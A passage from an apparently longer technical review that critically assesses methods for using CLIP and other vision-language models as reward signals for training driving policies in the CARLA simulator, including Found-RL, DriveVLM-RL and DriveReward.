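The best evidence for projection is still the textured version of MountainCar. When Huang and colleagues used projection for driving, the car barely moved, probably because the reward gave it no incentive to make progress. Projection doesn't add that incentive, and the experiment doesn't show whether projection made the score less sensitive to irrelevant features.

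Projection can also discard important information. A pedestrian in the lane may change the image's vector mostly in directions perpendicular to the line between the vectors for "a car" and "a car is driving safely". At α = 1, the reward would then hardly respond to the pedestrian.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on driving images

Fine-tuning CLIP helps with pictures that look unlike its pretraining images and with differences too small for the original model to score reliably. It produced clear gains in the experiments on robot arms and distracted drivers described earlier. But it may also make CLIP worse at handling other kinds of picture, as Crabbé and colleagues found after fine-tuning it on ImageNet.

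Qu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found-RL*, fine-tuned CLIP on a much larger set of driving images than the 500 used for CLIP-RLDrive. They recorded 480 drives by automated experts in CARLA, which gave about 1.37 million pairs of situations and actions. The images are coloured bird's-eye views, which were probably rare in the original CLIP's training data. They generated a caption for each image from the recorded speed, route command and controls, using phrases such as "The car is moving slowly" and "Braking". They trained a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B-16, for 10 passes through the data.

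To check the result, Qu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 20,000 held-out pictures and had it pick the expert's action from 30 descriptions. It mostly chose correctly. It mainly confused neighbouring actions, such as "braking" and "braking hard", and rarely confused left with right. This is good evidence that the model can read these drawings. However, Qu and colleagues don't compare it with the original CLIP, so the size of the gain is unknown, and they don't say whether the held-out pictures came from different towns.

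Qu and colleagues also removed a short stretch of the recordings before every collision, so the model saw few situations in which a crash was about to happen. This is a serious gap because a policy early in its training often gets into such situations. Fine-tuning has in effect added a fourth set of data to the three described at the start, so a scene can now also be unfamiliar because the experts never drove into it.

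Changing less of the model may limit the loss of robustness. CLIP-RLDrive trained only the last layer, and *DriveReward* describes freezing the image encoder and training only the language part of a larger model. Neither project compared this with full fine-tuning in a new setting, so its value for driving rewards remains uncertain.

Fine-tuning can also target spurious cues. Kim and colleagues reduced CLIP's errors about missing objects by adding edited photographs to the training data, and Dreyer and colleagues weakened a misleading colour cue by varying it at random. For a driving reward, researchers could use two pictures of the same street, one with a police car's lights on and one with them off, and give both the same caption. This should make CLIP less likely to associate the lights with a crash. The method only works for cues that someone has already found, and the gain may not carry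 over to other pictures, since Kim and colleagues saw a much smaller improvement on their second collection.

### Found-RL: putting speed and route into the prompt

A single picture can't show the car's speed, so Qu and colleagues put it in the text. The simulator provides the speed and the route command, and these determine which sentences CLIP compares with the picture.

Four speed bands and six commands, such as turning left at the intersection or following the lane, make 24 contexts. Each context has 30 candidate actions, one for every combination of six pedal actions and five steering actions. The full library therefore has 720 sentences, but CLIP compares the picture with only the 30 that fit the current speed and command. Otherwise the probability would spread over hundreds of sentences, most of them about speeds and commands that don't apply.

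CLIP's similarities become probabilities through the usual formula for choosing among options:

P(a) = exp(τ × sim(image, sentence for a)) / Σ exp(τ × sim(image, sentence for a′))

The sum runs over all 30 actions, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The agent's own action a then earns a margin:

m = max(0, P(a) − highest P among clearly different actions)

Similar actions, such as "braking" and "braking hard", don't compete with each other. Finally, the margin becomes a bonus on top of a hand-written reward:

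r = r_hand-written + λ × clip((m − μ) / σ, −1, 1)

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the margins, and λ sets the weight of the bonus.

As an invented example, suppose the car is approaching a stopped van, and CLIP gives "braking" a probability of 0.50, "braking hard" 0.30, "idling" 0.10 and "accelerating" 0.02, all while going straight. An agent that brakes has a margin of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and one that accelerates has a margin of 0. If the running mean and standard deviation are both 0.20, braking earns a bonus of 1 and accelerating earns −1.

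This design removes one weakness of VLM-RL, in which a uniform shift in the raw score changes the target speed. Here, if darkness lowers all 30 similarities by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. The design also roughly solves the problem of the car's own speed, though the top band starts at 4.5, presumably in metres per second, so 20 km/h and 50 km/h produce the same prompt. The text does not describe how other road users are moving, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and one walking towards the road would get the same 30 sentences.

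The margin and its normalisation may cause new errors:

- The bonus is highest where CLIP is most certain, so an agent could gain by spending time in scenes that are easy to classify, such as a long wait at a red light.
- The bonus for an action depends on the agent's recent average. In the example, if the running mean rose to 0.45, the same braking would earn −0.25.
- If CLIP became less certain in a new town, all the margins would shrink. The normalisation would then adapt and stretch the remaining differences back to full size, even if they were mostly noise.

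Qu and colleagues tested the bonus on two CARLA benchmarks using DrQ-v2, a learning algorithm for policies that take images as input. On Leaderboard, the policy trained in four towns and drove in those four and two new ones. On NoCrash, it trained in Town 1 and drove in Towns 1 and 2. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Test | Success rate without bonus | Success rate with bonus | Vehicle collisions per km without bonus | Vehicle collisions per km with bonus |
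|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, six towns | 38 ± 13% | 57 ± 6% | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |
| NoCrash, Town 1 | 66 ± 12% | 65 ± 5% | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.17 |
| NoCrash, Town 2 | 77 ± 6% | 71 ± 11% | 1.27 ± 0.33 | 0.73 ± 0.51 |

Average collision rates fell in all three tests, but no difference in the table is more than about 2.3 times its standard error, which is too little to rule out chance with three runs. The success rate on NoCrash didn't improve.

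The main result is a Leaderboard *driving score* of 0.77, compared with 0.56 without the bonus. This score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and decreases with each infraction. On average, the policy completed 0.77 of each route and had an infraction factor of 0.90. The driving score could also be 0.77 only if nearly all infractions happened on drives that covered almost no distance. Infractions lowered the other DrQ-v2 policies' scores by 0.05 or 0.06, so a score slightly above 0.7 would be more plausible.

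The CLIP bonus would then match another method in the same paper, which scored 0.72. In that method, a larger vision-language model suggests actions, and training pushes the policy's value estimates to favour them. It reached a 60 per cent success rate on Leaderboard without any CLIP score. But in Town 2 it had 1.51 vehicle collisions per kilometre, twice as many as the policy with the CLIP bonus.

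Qu and colleagues compare training with and without the bonus, but they don't test the bonus with the speed and command removed from the prompts, or with a plain similarity in place of the margin, so we can't tell which part of it helped. They also tried the bonus with only one learning algorithm, and the CLIP-RLDrive results show that a bonus can help one algorithm and hurt another.

The Town 2 results don't test the reward in an unfamiliar place either, because the policy was trained on the reward in Town 1 and then drove in Town 2 without it. CLIP's fine-tuning data may even include Town 2, since Qu and colleagues don't list the towns in their recordings. They also disabled collisions with poles, fences and plants, because the bird's-eye view doesn't show them. This makes training fairer, but the results don't cover hazards missing from that view.

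### DriveVLM-RL: a risk sentence that changes with the scene

In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues keep VLM-RL's two fixed sentences and add another whenever a vulnerable road user appears. The reward for one step works as follows:

1. CLIP compares the bird's-eye view with the two fixed sentences, as in VLM-RL. This gives the static score.
2. A small object detector, YOLOv8, searches the front-camera picture for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds none, the static score is used alone.
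3. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, looks at the last few frames, explains briefly what is happening, and selects one of ten descriptions, such as "A cyclist is crossing the road ahead".
4. CLIP compares the latest camera picture with that description and with the clear-road sentence. This gives the dynamic score.

The dynamic score and the total are

dynamic = 0.5 × sim(camera image, clear-road sentence) − 0.5 × sim(camera image, risk sentence)

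total = static + dynamic

The total then sets a target speed, and factors for lane position, heading and stability multiply the speed reward, as in VLM-RL. A collision replaces the whole reward with a large penalty.

The larger model only selects the sentence, and CLIP still produces the score. Qwen3-VL might correctly detect from several frames that a pedestrian has started to cross, but CLIP then has to match "crossing" to a single image. Two of the ten descriptions are "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" and "A pedestrian is directly ahead on the road". If CLIP treats sentences largely as bags of words, the two may get nearly the same score, and the information about movement would be lost. A simple alternative would be to give each of the ten descriptions a fixed penalty and leave CLIP out of this step. Huang and colleagues don't report such a version.

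When the detector misses something, the system falls back on the fixed sentences, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the static score is −0.010, and a cyclist ahead gives a similarity of 0.20 to the clear-road sentence and 0.28 to the risk sentence. The dynamic score is −0.040 and the total is −0.050. With the paper's example range of −0.1 to 0.2 and a maximum speed of 30 km/h, the target speed is 5 km/h. If the detector misses the cyclist, the target speed is 9 km/h. Poor light, bad weather and partly hidden objects can cause a miss, so the extra protection may fail in the same unfamiliar scenes where CLIP's own score is least reliable.

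The detector's list also leaves out some hazards. The ten descriptions include "An obstacle is on the road" and "A construction zone is ahead", but neither obstacles nor construction zones can trigger the larger model. By the paper's definition, a mattress in the lane would get the obstacle description only if a person, cycle, motorcycle or animal was also in view.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that the detector preserves most of the larger model's information. They argue that if it finds a share ρ of the dangerous situations, the average reward signal keeps at least a share ρ of its value. But the proof assumes that the signal is never negative in dangerous situations. In their own recordings it's strongly negative whenever a cyclist is in the way, so the guarantee doesn't cover such situations. They also don't measure ρ, because they counted detections in four recordings without an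 independent record of what was there. The chosen detector called the larger model for between 11 and 66 per cent of frames in these recordings. In one example, a smaller version of the detector missed a distant pedestrian. In others, it mistook a fire hydrant for a person.

The tenth description, "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles", is for cases with no danger, such as when a person is more than 50 metres away. The formula treats it as the risk sentence and subtracts its similarity, so a better match with "clear with no obstacles" wrongly lowers the target speed. This should usually do little harm, because the clear-road sentence is so similar that the two nearly cancel.

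**A wider score range.** The example range is ten times as wide as VLM-RL's, so an error of 0.003 in CLIP's score changes the target speed by 1 per cent of the maximum instead of 10 per cent. This makes the reward less sensitive to small shifts in score between towns, but it weakens the response to a real hazard by the same factor.

Huang and colleagues compared DriveVLM-RL with VLM-RL in traffic that included pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. On ten test routes in the training town, DriveVLM-RL had a success rate of 57 ± 15 per cent, against 40 ± 0 per cent for VLM-RL. Its average collision speed was 1.75 ± 3.02 km/h, against 10.09 ± 5.93 km/h. Each difference is only about twice its standard error. DriveVLM-RL also had more collisions per test drive, 0.20 against 0.10, though these figures varied a lot between runs.

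In training, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 41 to 19 per cent, a much larger change than the variation between runs. But collisions per kilometre were about the same, at 1.61 for DriveVLM-RL and 1.50 for VLM-RL. The paper doesn't explain why only the first measure improved.

The next table shows Huang and colleagues' results after they removed parts of the system or changed the size of the larger model. The full system's figures are averages over three training runs, while each variant's come from a single run.

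| Version | Success rate | Collision speed (km/h) | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| Bird's-eye view instead of front camera for the dynamic score | 43% | 3.87 | 0.31 |
| Larger model called for every frame | 30% | 7.38 | 0.50 |
| CLIP total used directly as the reward | 40% | 9.46 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters | 43% | 3.58 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters | 60% | 1.42 | 0.18 |

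Surprisingly, calling the larger model for every frame made driving much worse. Huang and colleagues give two explanations. The model sometimes reported hazards on an empty road that weren't there, which added false penalties. The extra computation also delayed the rewards, so they lagged behind the policy's updates. If the first explanation is right, the detector may help mainly by keeping the larger model's mistakes out of the reward, though it also saves time. A test without the delay would show whether the false penalties alone make driving worse.

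With the bird's-eye view, the larger model tended to choose descriptions of position over descriptions of movement. This supports the idea that camera images contain useful cues about what people will do next.

None of these single runs is strong evidence on its own, because the full system's success rate varied by 15 points between runs. It's also unclear how many drives some figures are based on, since one run on ten routes can produce a success rate of 40 or 50 per cent, but not 43. The difference between the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters is too small to interpret.

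No variant kept the detector and the larger model but used a fixed sentence, such as "a pedestrian or cyclist is on the road", instead of the changing one. That comparison matters most for the central claim, because the benefit could come simply from mentioning pedestrians and cyclists. Huang and colleagues also tested the full system's policy in four towns where it hadn't trained. It collided at lower speeds than the policies of two other systems, but it reached only about 6 per cent of its destinations. The policy drove without CLIP, so these results don't show how well the reward would work in those towns.

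Huang and colleagues also applied the reward to a recording from a real car passing an obstacle. The total reward was positive on the clear road, turned negative near the obstacle and then recovered. The reward can therefore respond sensibly to a real scene, but one recording isn't enough to tell how often it does. They mentioned *DriveMind* (2025), another driving system with two vision-language models, but didn't include it among the 11 methods they tested against.

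### DriveReward: assessing the planned path

*DriveReward* moves further from CLIP. Its reward model has about 1 billion parameters and takes as input a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the car's planned path. It writes a short explanation and then scores the path on seven criteria, such as collisions, progress and comfort.

This score depends directly on the planned action, unlike a CLIP similarity. The same picture can get a high score with a path that stops behind a cyclist and a low score with one that hits the cyclist. The training data include such contrasts because, for each picture, the researchers collected the human driver's path, paths from other recordings and paths generated by planning software. This should limit the influence of spurious cues. A wet road or a parked ambulance looks the same for every path in a picture, so the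 model can't use it alone to identify the safer path.

The written explanation appears to make the model more accurate. When the researchers trained the model without it, accuracy on collisions fell from 80.6 to 71.3 per cent, and the average error in the progress score rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Removing a component that teaches the model about three-dimensional layout lowered collision accuracy by only 1.5 points.

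The researchers then used the predicted scores to train driving policies. On NAVSIM, the source of the reward model's training data, one policy's overall score rose from 80.8 to 82.2 and a larger policy's rose from 85.6 to 86.8. Training with rule-based scores instead, which are calculated from the true positions of roads and vehicles, raised them to 83.3 and 87.9. In this familiar setting, the reward model therefore produced roughly half the improvement that the rule-based scores did.

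The more interesting test used Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator. The reward model had learned to score paths from real recordings, so the simulated images differed substantially from its training data.

| Reward for the policy | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| *DriveReward*'s predicted score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
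| Rule-based score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based score plus predicted command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

This is the only remedy here that researchers tested by training a policy in a setting unlike the reward model's training data. The policy gained 11 points, compared with 15 from the rule-based score. The change of setting may not explain the gap, because the predicted score also fell short of the rule-based score on NAVSIM. The experiment didn't include a CLIP reward, so we can't tell whether CLIP would have done worse. All three rewards also made the driving much less comfortable.

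The reward model was far less useful for choosing between good plans. Given four plans from the same driving model, it raised the overall score from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best plan would have given 93.0. The plans it chose made more progress, but their collision score fell slightly, from 98.4 to 98.0. Like CLIP, this model seems to have difficulty with small differences between similar situations.

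The model can also inherit errors from the rule-based calculations that produced most of its training labels. Writing an explanation for each path is slow, too. Qu and colleagues measured 1.26 outputs per second for a driving model built on the same base, InternVL3-1B. At that rate, a million steps processed one after another would take about nine days, compared with an hour and a half for CLIP.

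Uncertainty estimates could in principle indicate that a scene is unfamiliar, but none of these systems uses them to decide when its reward is unreliable. Found-RL's margin comes closest, since it falls to zero when CLIP doesn't clearly favour the agent's action, but it won't help when CLIP is confident and wrong.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error addressed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline projection | Features that change both similarities equally | Helped in MountainCar; in driving, the car barely moved |
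| Fine-tuning on driving images | Unfamiliar graphics and differences too small for CLIP | Good action recognition on held-out CARLA images (Qu and colleagues); no comparison with the original CLIP and no test in a new setting |
| Fine-tuning on edited images | Spurious cues that researchers have identified | Fewer errors on everyday photographs; no driving test |
| Speed and route in the prompt, with a margin-based bonus | The car's own speed, and shifts that affect all sentences equally | Fewer collisions on average over three runs, but within the variation between runs; no test of the separate parts (Qu and colleagues) |
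| Risk sentence chosen by a larger model | Missing pedestrians and cyclists, and some blindness to motion | Fewer training episodes with a collision, but no fewer collisions per kilometre; one run per variant (Huang and colleagues) |
| Generative model that scores the planned path | Scores that depend on the picture but not on the action | Improved a policy in CARLA after learning from real recordings; little help in choosing between good plans (*DriveReward*) |
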